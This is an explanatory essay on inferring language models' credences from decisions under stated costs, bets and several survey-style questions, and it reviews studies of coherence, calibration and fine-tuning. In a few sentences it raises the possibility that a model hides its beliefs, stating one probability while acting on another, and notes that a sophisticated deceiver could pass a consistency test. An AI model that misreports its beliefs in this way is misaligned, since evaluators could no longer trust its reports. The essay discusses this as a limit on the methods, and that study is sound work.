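An observer can also move the threshold of a yes/no question by stating what each kind of mistake will cost. Suppose a language model has to decide whether to issue a rain warning for tomorrow. If failing to warn of rain costs far more than a false alarm, the model should warn even when it thinks rain unlikely. The observer can vary the costs, see where the decision changes, and infer the model's credence in rain.

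### How costs set the threshold

Let a false alarm cost t and a miss cost 1 − t, where t is between 0 and 1, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A model with a credence of c in rain expects these costs:

Warning: (1 − c) × t

Not warning: c × (1 − t)

Warning has the lower expected cost when (1 − c)t is less than c(1 − t). Adding ct to both sides turns this into t < c. The model should therefore warn whenever its credence c exceeds t, so its switch point equals its credence.

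The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss, so only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11.

This table shows what a model with a credence of 0.76 in rain should do at nine thresholds, when the two costs always add up to 10:

| Threshold | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of not warning | Decision |
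|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 0.24 | 6.84 | Warn |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 0.48 | 6.08 | Warn |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 0.72 | 5.32 | Warn |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 0.96 | 4.56 | Warn |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1.20 | 3.80 | Warn |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 1.44 | 3.04 | Warn |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 1.68 | 2.28 | Warn |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 1.92 | 1.52 | Don't warn |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.76 | Don't warn |

The model warns at 0.7 but not at 0.8, so its credence is between those numbers. Bisection would find the same range in three or four questions, but asking all nine also tests the method, because only ten of the 512 possible sets of yes/no answers fit a fixed credence. A model that answered at random would produce one of those ten about 2% of the time.

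This design involves only one uncertain event, so a preference for known chances can't affect the answer, as it could in a comparison with a lottery draw. But the model now has to accept the costs as stated.

### Threshold costs and the squared error

The observer could instead ask the model for a probability p and score it by squared error. The penalty is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. For a model with credence c in rain, the expected penalty is c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p², which is smallest when p = c.

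Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use an identity that connects this score with the warnings. The squared error is twice the total cost of the threshold decisions, added up over every t from 0 to 1. To see why, take a model that warns at every threshold below p and at none above it:

- If it rains, the warnings cost nothing, but each failure to warn costs 1 − t. Adding these costs up from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2.
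- If it stays dry, each warning costs t. Adding these costs up from 0 to p gives p²/2.

Doubling either result gives the squared error, and nine thresholds are enough to approximate it closely. If it rains, the model in the table chooses wrongly at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, for a total loss of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 on the original scale. The thresholds are 0.1 apart, so the estimate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. The exact squared error is 0.24², or about 0.058. If it stays dry, the estimate is 0.56 and the exact figure is 0.578.

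A rational model with a credence of 0.76 therefore does best to report 0.76 under the squared-error score, and to switch answers where the stated costs set the threshold at 0.76, so many forced choices measure the same credence as one scored report. Kerbel's coin game has the same structure, with a random chance of heads in place of the threshold.

Sun and colleagues cite Schervish's more general theorem that every proper scoring rule for a yes/no event is a mixture of threshold costs. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so it penalises mistakes near 0 and 1 more heavily.

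### Problems with known probabilities

To test whether real models behave this way, Sun and colleagues wrote problems with known correct probabilities. A model saw a table of earlier samples, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome, and judged a new sample. The share of positive outcomes depended only on how many features were active. The tables reproduced the intended shares exactly, and the correct probabilities ranged from 1/50 to 49/50. In separate conversations, the model stated a probability under a squared-error score and made a decision at each of the nine thresholds above.

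These are the shares of cases in which the nine decisions had a single switch point:

| Model and reasoning | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high effort | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.902 | 0.841 |
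| Llama 4, with reasoning | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.878 | 0.563 |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 0.714 | 0.588 | 0.453 | 0.445 |

For the top three settings, the switch points were also close to the stated probabilities. The method therefore works for strong models that reason, at least when the evidence is a table of numbers and the decision is about an abstract label.

Sun and colleagues also measured regret, which is how much more a decision costs on average than the best decision, given the correct probability. They split regret into two parts. Belief loss is the regret the model would have if it acted on its stated probability, and the optimisation residual is the rest.

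Suppose the correct probability of a positive outcome is 0.6 and both kinds of mistake cost 5. The expected cost is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the positive label and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for the negative label. A model that states 0.45 and picks the negative label has a regret of 1, all of it belief loss. A model that states 0.70 and picks the negative label has the same regret, but all of it is optimisation residual. A model that states 0.45 and picks the positive label has a regret of 0, made up of a belief loss of 1 and a residual of −1. The negative residual suggests that the model acted on a better probability than the one it stated.

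Reasoning mainly improved how GPT-5.5 used its probabilities. With three features, reasoning at medium effort lowered its residual from 0.022 to 0.000 and its belief loss only from 0.007 to 0.005, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible regret. Some of the belief loss may not be a mistake, since the prompt didn't say that only the number of active features mattered. When Sun and colleagues instead scored models against the outcomes of earlier samples with exactly the same features, average regret fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five.

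A poor decision could mean that the model used a different probability from the one it stated, or that it couldn't work out what the costs implied. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.5's decisions agreed with its stated probabilities under three conditions:

| What the model had when deciding | No reasoning | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence, in a separate conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
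| The evidence and its earlier stated probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Only its stated probability | 87.7% | 100% |

Without reasoning, agreement stayed between 87.0% and 89.9% even when the prompt supplied the probability. Either the model had trouble applying the costs, or it didn't fully adopt the supplied probability. At this rate, about one decision in nine disagrees with the stated probability, so an observer should fit a curve to all nine decisions instead of stopping at the first switch. With reasoning, the few disagreements almost vanished when the prompt supplied the probability, which suggests that the model had used slightly different probabilities in separate conversations.

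### Credence and valuation

A switch point equals the credence only if the model cares about the stated costs and nothing else. Suppose it considers being caught in unexpected rain r times as bad as the prompt says. It then warns when

r × c/(1 − c) > t/(1 − t).

The odds at the switch point are r times the odds on rain, so different pairs of credence and valuation can produce the same switch point:

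| Credence in rain | How many times worse than stated unexpected rain seems | Switch point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.31 | 9 | 0.80 |

These three models make the same decision at every threshold, so an observer can't tell them apart by using finer thresholds. An observer who assumes that r = 1 will conclude that each model has a credence of 0.80.

Asking about dry weather as well can reveal some valuations but not others. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.50 in rain and weighs every miss four times as heavily as stated, whatever the subject. It switches at 0.80 both for rain warnings and for announcements of dry weather. The two numbers add up to 1.60 instead of 1, which reveals the problem.

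Now suppose the model objects only to unexpected rain. For an announcement of dry weather, unexpected rain is a false alarm, so the model announces dry weather only at thresholds below 0.20. The switch points of 0.80 and 0.20 add to 1, just as they would for a model with a credence of 0.80 and no preferences. Testing the model on lottery draws wouldn't reveal this preference either, because the model has no special dislike of losing tickets.

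Economists have the same difficulty with people. A farmer whose crops die in dry weather may value a dollar four times as much if the weather stays dry as if it rains. With a credence of 0.50 in dry weather, the farmer would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry, and so would someone who has no crops and a credence of 0.80.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states that for any credence strictly between 0 and 1, some way of valuing payoffs in each outcome would produce the same choices, so choices between bets can't determine the credence on their own. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) notes that fixing the relative valuations determines the belief, and vice versa. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), assuming that valuations don't depend on the outcome is harmless if one only wants to predict choices.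 The assumption is reasonable for identifying beliefs only if one is confident that the agent has no stake in the outcome.

This favours questions about outcomes that a model has little reason to prefer or avoid. The label of an abstract sample seems to be such an outcome, but a patient's illness doesn't, because developers train models to avoid harm.

### Bets

A bet is also a decision with costs. If a ticket costs 70 cents and pays a dollar when it rains, buying it loses 70 cents if it stays dry, and declining it forgoes a gain of 30 cents if it rains. The threshold for buying is therefore a 0.70 probability of rain.

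A model's attitude to risk can also affect its choices between bets. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in rain and values x dollars at √x. Offered either a sure payment or a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, it prefers the sure payment once that exceeds 0.80² = 0.64 dollars. An observer who ignores risk would infer a credence of 0.64. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make it rational for a model to behave differently in betting contexts. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites work in which models' bets on prediction markets often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately. Such a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the stated confidence was wrong, since the model may have been avoiding risk. Lottery comparisons avoid this problem because they have either no payoffs or the same prize for both options.

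Rewarding people for reporting their credence in an answer can also distort which answer they give. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, consider someone who answers a multiple-choice question and then earns a further reward for accurately judging how likely the answer is to be right. If one option is obviously wrong, the person may earn more by picking it and reporting that it is certainly wrong.

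Suppose a model has credences of 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0 in four options. A right answer earns one point, and the confidence report earns two points minus twice its squared error. If the model picks the first option and reports 0.40, its expected score is 0.40 + 2 × 0.76 = 1.92 points. If it picks the last option and reports 0, it gets 2 points for certain.

Pęski and Stewart show how to avoid this with a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, a standard way to elicit valuations. It amounts to Kerbel's coin game, where the claim is the respondent's own answer and the reported confidence determines whether the bet is on the claim or the coin. An honest respondent with credence c in the answer wins with probability (1 + c²)/2, which is 0.58 for the favourite option and 0.50 for the impossible one, so the respondent no longer gains by picking a bad answer.

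### Testing a stated belief without knowing the costs

An observer can test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions, even without knowing how the model values outcomes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a belief should sum up all the relevant information the model has about the outcome. Once the observer knows the belief, the model's action should therefore give no further information about the outcome.

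Suppose a model states a probability of illness of 0.30 for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 patients as ill, of whom 20 are, and the other 60 as healthy, although 10 of them are ill. Its stated probabilities are well calibrated, but the illness rate is 50% among the patients it diagnosed as ill and about 17% among the rest. Its diagnoses must have drawn on information that its stated probabilities left out.

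This test needs no assumption about how bad the model considers each kind of error, provided that its valuations depend only on the action and the outcome. A model that gives more weight to avoiding missed diagnoses will diagnose more patients at every stated probability, but that weight doesn't help it pick out the sick patients among those with the same stated probability.

The second condition is that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that such data can test only these two conditions. If both hold, the data fit some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs.

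They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action carried some extra information about the outcome. To measure how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted the outcome from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. On average, adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions by these amounts:

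| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The figures for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are consistent with no reduction. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly in the wrong direction only for Llama on fever.

A model can fail the test without hiding what it believes. If its stated probabilities are noisy copies of the ones it acts on, its actions will carry information that its stated probabilities lack, even though it reports as well as it can. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the model holds the stated belief. A model that chose its actions and probabilities at random would satisfy the first condition, and Yamin and colleagues say that a sophisticated deceiver could satisfy both.

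### Preferences that survive instructions

An observer who accepts a model's stated probabilities can infer from its choices how it weighs mistakes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* for the same four model settings and medical conditions. They asked for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then found the costs of misses, false alarms and deferral that best explained the decisions. Only the ratios of these costs can be recovered, because more noise can offset multiplying them all by the same factor.

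The models described their own preferences badly. Their decisions agreed with their stated probabilities and the costs they said they would use in 24% to 60% of cases. With costs inferred from their choices instead, agreement was 61% to 82%.

Stating the costs in the prompt usually moved the implied ratios in the right direction, but some moved only part of the way and others went too far. GPT-5's ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. The remaining gap from the target reflects a leftover preference, which an observer who infers a credence from the switch point would mistake for belief.

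Supplying a probability in the prompt also raised the implied cost of deferring, because the models deferred less. Showing a model its own stated probability may therefore make its decisions more consistent without revealing how it would have decided if it hadn't seen that probability.

Later models follow stated costs better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested six models at three levels of reasoning on whether to send patients to an emergency department. They stated seven cost ratios, ranging from a missed emergency being 100 times less serious than an unnecessary referral to 100 times more serious. GPT-5.4 followed these ratios closely even with minimal reasoning, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so when they reasoned. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted their decisions in the right direction, but too little,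 especially at the extreme ratios. Stating the probability threshold for referral instead of the costs gave similar results.

Such a muted response distorts the recovered credence just as giving a supposition too little weight does, making a credence of 0.80 look higher than 0.80.

When the prompt doesn't say how serious each kind of error is, a recommendation may reveal more about the model's preferences than about its credences. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies, while sending about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. Yet GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was very good at ranking patients by risk. When the prompt said that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini recognised roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.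 So a recommendation to stay at home doesn't show that the model gave an emergency a low probability. Preferences aren't the whole explanation, though, because the service recognised fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals.

### Training models to choose coherently

Small models often fail to apply even simple costs to their own stated beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. The 200 test cases came from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. In one case, the model had to judge whether a student who had passed none of nine courses would drop out.

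For each case, they first asked for a probability without mentioning any decision. They then presented the same evidence with one of five pairs of costs, which set thresholds between 0.091 and 0.909, and asked for a probability and an action together. They described each decision in eight ways that should all lead to the same choice:

| Class | Framings |
|---|---|
| Protection against a loss | Intervention, insurance |
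| Offsetting a risk | Betting, trading |
| A sure payment or one that depends on the event | Two versions |
| Abstract ratios | Relative costs of mistakes, relative rewards for correct actions |

When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response. Mentioning the payoffs shifted the stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation.

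That shift undermines the method, which assumes that the credence stays fixed while the costs change. Suppose a model's credence in rain is 0.76 when it isn't thinking about costs, but drops to 0.66 whenever a false alarm is the more expensive mistake. It warns when the threshold is 0.6 but not when it is 0.7, so its credence appears to be between 0.6 and 0.7. The answers don't reveal the problem, because they switch only once, as they would if the credence were fixed.

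Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. Some models learned to give only the short answer, and others learned to write out the calculation. When they wrote out the calculation, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings.

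New subjects hardly affected how well the models applied the costs, but new framings did. When training had left out a whole class of framings, models that gave short answers still misapplied the costs in 16% to 43% of cases from that class. New framings had little effect on how stable these models kept the probability, but new subjects made its shifts two to three times as large.

Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of the cases. The threshold depends on both costs, so if either is missing, the coherent response is to identify what is missing and make no choice. Before training, models that answered directly identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of cases. Short-answer training raised this to at least 85%. The system that usually performed best used one model to check for missing costs and another to make the choice if none were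 missing. For five of the six models, this system got 88% to 99% of cases entirely right.

Training can also improve choices without improving stated beliefs much. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on hail forecasts with known probabilities. Rewarding good decisions reduced regret by 0.184 but belief loss by only 0.020. Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced belief loss by 0.125, but regret fell by only 0.024 when the model made its decisions in a separate conversation. The model trained on decisions may have learned to issue warnings directly from the weather report, without estimating a probability, in which case its switch points needn't reflect any probability it would state.

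Yamin and colleagues' training creates a different problem for an observer, because it teaches a model to derive its choices from the probability it states. If such a model states a probability of 0.76 and its choices then switch between 0.7 and 0.8, the agreement shows that the training worked, but it is little independent evidence that 0.76 was the model's credence.

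## Inferring one credence from many answers

Suppose an observer asks a language model about tomorrow's rain in several ways. Its answers to questions about lottery draws imply a credence of 0.80, its answers about rain warnings with stated costs imply one between 0.70 and 0.80, and it states a probability of 0.75. It is better to treat every answer as evidence about one underlying number, and to estimate from many cases how noisy and biased each question is, than to average the figures. An average would give a noisy or biased question as much weight as a good one. Behavioural scientists often treat people's answers as evidence in this way. Ibeling and colleagues describe a common assumption that answers on a sliding or seven-point scale are noisy reflections of some psychological mechanism. Smolin and Wilder apply the same idea to language models.

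### Fitting one number to several answers

A case is one thing to judge, such as one day's weather or one patient. The method gives each case a latent credence z between 0 and 1. A prior describes how common each value of z is across cases, and each question has a response curve:

logit Pr(yes to question j) = aⱼ + bⱼ logit(z).

This is the response model for a single yes/no question, except that each question has its own bias and sharpness. A question's threshold is the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which occurs when logit(z) = −aⱼ/bⱼ.

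The sharpness must be positive, so that a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder point out that without some restriction on the curves, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, the first decimal place of z could record the answer to the first question, the second the answer to the second, and so on. That number would fit the answers perfectly, but it would not be a degree of belief.

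The method also assumes that the answers are independent given z. So if a model that says "yes" to one question about a day tends to say "yes" to the others, the method attributes the whole tendency to the shared credence.

The observer starts by fitting the prior and the curves to a set of training cases. Nobody knows the credence in any of these cases, so the probability of one case's answers is a sum over all the values it could have:

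Pr(answers) = Σ Pr(z) × Pr(answer 1 | z) × Pr(answer 2 | z) × …

The observer first chooses the prior and set of curves that make the answers to all the training cases most probable. The observer then keeps these fixed and applies Bayes' theorem to a new case, weighting each possible credence by its prior probability times the probability of the observed answers given that credence. To test the method, the observer can hide an answer, infer the credence from the others, and predict the hidden one.

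Suppose three questions ask whether to take an umbrella, whether it will rain, and whether to cancel a picnic, and the training cases show that their thresholds are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a sharpness of 2. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the credence has only five possible values, all equally likely beforehand. The odds of a "yes" are (odds on rain / odds at the threshold)². For a credence of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.8, the odds are (2.33/4)² = 0.34, a probability of 25%.

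| Credence in rain | "Yes" at 0.3 | "Yes" at 0.5 | "Yes" at 0.8 | Probability of this credence after "yes, yes, no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 16% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 6% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 84% | 25% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 99% | 84% | 13% |

On a new day, the model answers "yes", "yes" and "no". If its credence is 0.7, the probability of these answers is 0.97 × 0.84 × 0.75 = 0.61. The same products for all five credences add up to 1.25, so the probability that the credence is 0.7 is 0.61/1.25, or 49%. The average credence, weighted by the last column, is 0.64. Without noise, the credence would have to be between 0.5 and 0.8, but with noise there is a 13% chance that it is 0.9 and the "no" was a slip.

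Suppose the observer hides the first answer and predicts it from the other two. A "yes" at the 0.3 threshold is then 87% likely, compared with 67% before any answers. This prediction is correct, but a real test would measure how accurate such predictions are over many cases.

### What fixes the scale

Choices alone don't determine the numbers on this scale. Doubling the logit of every latent credence would turn 0.7 into 0.84 and 0.9 into 0.99, but if the observer also halved every sharpness, the predicted answers wouldn't change. They also wouldn't change if the observer added a constant to every logit and adjusted the biases to match.

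Smolin and Wilder anchor the scale with the one question that asks for a numerical probability. They assume that, for cases with a latent credence of z, the model's stated probabilities average z, and they estimate the spread around that average from the data. For example, a model with a latent credence of 0.80 might state numbers that average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.09. They also ask for a verbal rating and a choice among ranges of probability, but they fit separate curves for these two questions.

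If a model exaggerates whenever it states a number, the latent credence inferred from its answers will be exaggerated too. Suppose a model acts on its credence but doubles the logit when stating it, so that it acts on 0.80 and says 0.94. The method fits its answers well and returns 0.94. An observer could still notice a mismatch, because when the prompt tells this model to act if the probability is above 0.20, it will start acting at an inferred latent credence of about 0.06. But the mismatch doesn't show whether the statements or the choices are on the right scale.

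Smolin and Wilder compared instructed and fitted thresholds for three models and found them closest in GPT-5.6 Terra, further apart in Qwen3 32B, and furthest apart in Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief, because their choices vary systematically with one number, but may not hold those beliefs directly as probabilities.

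An observer who distrusts stated numbers could anchor the scale with lottery draws instead, as long as the model's credences in the draws match their stated chances.

### Patients, werewolves and survey experiments

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

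- In kidney-disease screening, the model saw a patient's profile from a US national health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In Werewolf, a game of secret roles, it read part of a game played between language models and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf.
- In scientific forecasting, it read the materials of a social-science survey experiment and judged whether the average response was higher in condition A than in condition B.

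For each case, the model answered 16 questions at temperature 1, reasoning before each answer:

| Question | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| The probability as a number | 1 |
| A rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | 1 |
| A choice among five ranges of probability | 1 |
| A decision with no stated threshold, such as whether to screen the patient | 1 |
| The decision with a stated probability threshold | 4 |
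| The decision with stated costs of mistakes | 4 |
| A bet with stated payoffs | 4 |

The last three kinds used equivalent thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. For example, a stated threshold of 20%, a miss that is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 should all lead to the same choice.

Smolin and Wilder fitted each model separately in each domain and kept 20% of the cases for testing. They dropped any case in which one of the 16 answers was unreadable, which left Llama with only 63% of its Werewolf cases.

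The main test was to predict the 13 decisions from the answers to the three probability questions, and then the reverse. One measure of success was concordance, the chance that the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A second measure was R-squared, the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain. For the highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R-squared was 60% to 90%.

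Scores broadly rose with the models' general capability, and the less capable models scored much lower. In weak models, the probability of a "yes" rose only slightly and noisily with the latent credence. Strong models came closer to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed threshold.

Smolin and Wilder tried making the response curves more flexible and using two latent numbers per case instead of one, but neither change improved the method's predictions of the answers.

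In these tests, the observer had already seen how the model answered the same questions about other cases. Smolin and Wilder also predicted decisions in a framing or domain that the observer had never seen. For these predictions, they took the formula for comparing a claim with a known chance and replaced the chance with the threshold that the instructions imply. They used the same bias and sharpness for every framing.

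They fitted this formula to two framings and predicted the third, fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then did both at once. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R-squared was about 0.6 to 0.8. For less capable models, the predictions were considerably worse than those from fitting a separate curve to each question.

These transfer results seem to be the best evidence that the latent number works like a credence. If it only summarised how a model answers questions about kidney patients, we would not expect it to predict the model's bets about werewolves.

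The strongest models also nearly passed the test that Yamin and colleagues proposed for stated beliefs, because the models' decisions contained little information about the truth beyond what the latent credence gave.

The main weakness of the design is that none of the stated thresholds is above one third. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would give the same 12 answers whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.8, so only the other four questions could distinguish the two. A high concordance also doesn't mean that the method estimates each credence precisely, because even crude estimates will put most pairs in the right order if some patients are obviously at risk and others obviously aren't.

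### Is it enough to ask once?

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much of this predictive success an observer could get from the stated probability alone. They predicted each of the other 15 answers from that one number, and then from all the answers except the one they were predicting. Then they compared how far each method beat chance:

(concordance from the stated probability − 0.5) / (concordance from all other answers − 0.5).

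For example, if the stated probability gave a concordance of 0.87 and all the other answers gave 0.90, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The ratio was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak models, whose actions were also less closely related to their latent credences.

This suggests that, for questions of this kind, asking a strong model for a probability is usually enough to learn which cases it finds more probable. Fourteen more questions add little, so an elaborate forced-choice design is more useful for checking a stated probability than for replacing it. The extra questions add more with weaker models.

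Concordance depends only on order, so it would be just as high if a model exaggerated every number. The result therefore doesn't show that stated probabilities are on the right scale. It also doesn't show that a stated probability is nearly as good as the best possible forced-choice design, because the experiment compared it with only one particular set of questions, with one answer to each and stated thresholds between 5% and 33.3%. A series of lottery comparisons near the model's switch point might locate a credence much more precisely.

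The experiment also gave the models no obvious reason to misstate their credences. A model disposed to hide its beliefs, or trained to sound modest, might state one number and act on another. The models reasoned before every answer, so they may have written down a probability before making each decision. In that case, the agreement between the stated probabilities and the decisions shows that the models follow the same procedure each time, but it is weaker evidence of what they believed before they reasoned.

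Some of the evidence for asking directly comes from much older models. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and a Llama 2 chat model. It compared the confidence each model stated with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampling. On science questions, ChatGPT's was 0.234 for stated confidence and 0.256 for sampling, but the error for stated confidence fell to 0.065 when the model gave four possible answers with a probability for each. Sampling did better for Claude 1 on the science questions, with an error of 0.216 compared with 0.265 for stated confidence.

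### Calibration and recovery

Tian and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, not whether it matches the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in rain on half of all days and 0.5 on the rest, and both credences are well calibrated, so it rains on 70% of days. If the model states 0.7 every day, its statements are perfectly calibrated but never match its credence. Tian and colleagues similarly note that a system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

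One of their methods shows how calibration can improve without better access to the model's credence. They asked models to express confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" or "likely", and turned the phrases into numbers in two ways. The first used a survey of 123 people. The second used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, so if 60% of the answers it called "likely" were right, "likely" became 0.6. For GPT-4 on questions about common misconceptions, the second conversion lowered the calibration error from 0.241 to 0.082 without changing the model's choice of phrases.

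An accurate measurement of a model's credence can also look badly calibrated. If an overconfident model has a credence of 0.9 in answers that are right only 60% of the time, a perfect method would return 0.9. Someone deciding whether to rely on the answers would do better with a corrected figure of 0.6, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model was lying needs the 0.9, because that is how strongly the model believed what it said.

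The observer therefore has to test a recovered credence against the model's other answers, as Smolin and Wilder do, instead of against the facts.

### Credences that shift during reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, it may have no single credence to recover, because different lines of reasoning can lead to different credences. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 answers per case.

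A model's answers to the same case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning. Differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in those answers.

In a further experiment, they asked the model all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers given after the same piece of reasoning predicted each other better than answers given after different pieces did, sometimes by a wide margin. But answers given after different pieces still predicted each other to some extent, so the model's separate lines of thought tended to start from similar beliefs.

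Researchers should therefore say which credence they are reporting. Suppose a model's average stated probability for one case varies between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 0.10, and its answers after the same piece of reasoning also vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. An observer who asks 25 times after the same reasoning can estimate the average for that reasoning with a typical error of about 0.02. But that average could easily differ by 0.10 from the model's average over all its reasoning. To estimate the overall average, the observer should ask once after each of 25 new pieces of reasoning, which gives a typical error of about 0.03.

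The average after one piece of reasoning better predicts what the model will do next in that conversation, and the overall average better predicts what it will do in a new one, so neither is more correct. An observer who reports the overall average should also report how much the answers vary between pieces of reasoning. In Smolin and Wilder's main experiment, the models reasoned afresh before each of the 16 answers, so the latent credence reflects what separate runs had in common.

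### Contradictory answers

A language model may also give answers that no single credence would produce without noise. In the example with three questions, it might answer "no" at the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but "yes" at 0.8. The fitted model still returns an estimate of 0.41, the same as for the consistent answers "yes, no, no".

The estimates are equal because all three questions have the same sharpness. When sharpness is equal, moving a "yes" from one question to another multiplies the weight of every possible credence by the same factor, so the estimate depends only on the number of "yes" answers.

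The two sets of answers do differ in probability. Under the fitted model, "yes, no, no" has a probability of about 20% and "no, no, yes" about 0.2%. An observer should therefore report the probability of the answers along with the estimated credence. A few improbable sets among hundreds of cases are no cause for concern. But if the language model keeps giving "no, no, yes" when the observer repeats the questions about the same day, noise is a poor explanation, and the estimate of 0.41 doesn't describe the language model's behavior.

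Ibeling and colleagues note that checking every possible comparison for contradictions quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible outcomes, there are 1,024 claims about which of them will occur and more than 500,000 pairs of claims to compare.

Contradictory guesses may not be a mistake if the guesser has no exact credence. Builes and colleagues discuss someone who has no idea whether or how a die is loaded. Asked in turn whether it will land on each number from one to six, this person may guess "yes" every time, although at most one of these guesses can be true. To this person, neither answer to any of the questions seems better than the other.

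### Ranges instead of numbers

Builes and colleagues represent such a person by a set of credence functions, each of which assigns a number to every claim. The set contains all and only the functions that agree with every comparison the person makes. If someone thinks rain is more likely than no rain and makes no other comparison, her state is the whole interval above 0.5, including both 0.51 and 0.99.

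An observer who hears only her "yes" to "Will it rain?" also ends up with a range from 0.5 to 1, but that is because the observer lacks information about her credence. The comparativist holds that she has no more exact credence to find.

According to Builes and colleagues, it can be rational to move from a range to an exact credence without new evidence, but not from an exact credence to a range. If your credence in rain is 0.4, you should guess that a fair coin will land heads rather than that it will rain. If you widened your credence to a range from 0.3 to 0.7, it would be permissible to guess rain, which is a worse guess by your present credence. Narrowing that range to exactly 0.4 has no such drawback, because the range already permitted every guess that 0.4 permits.

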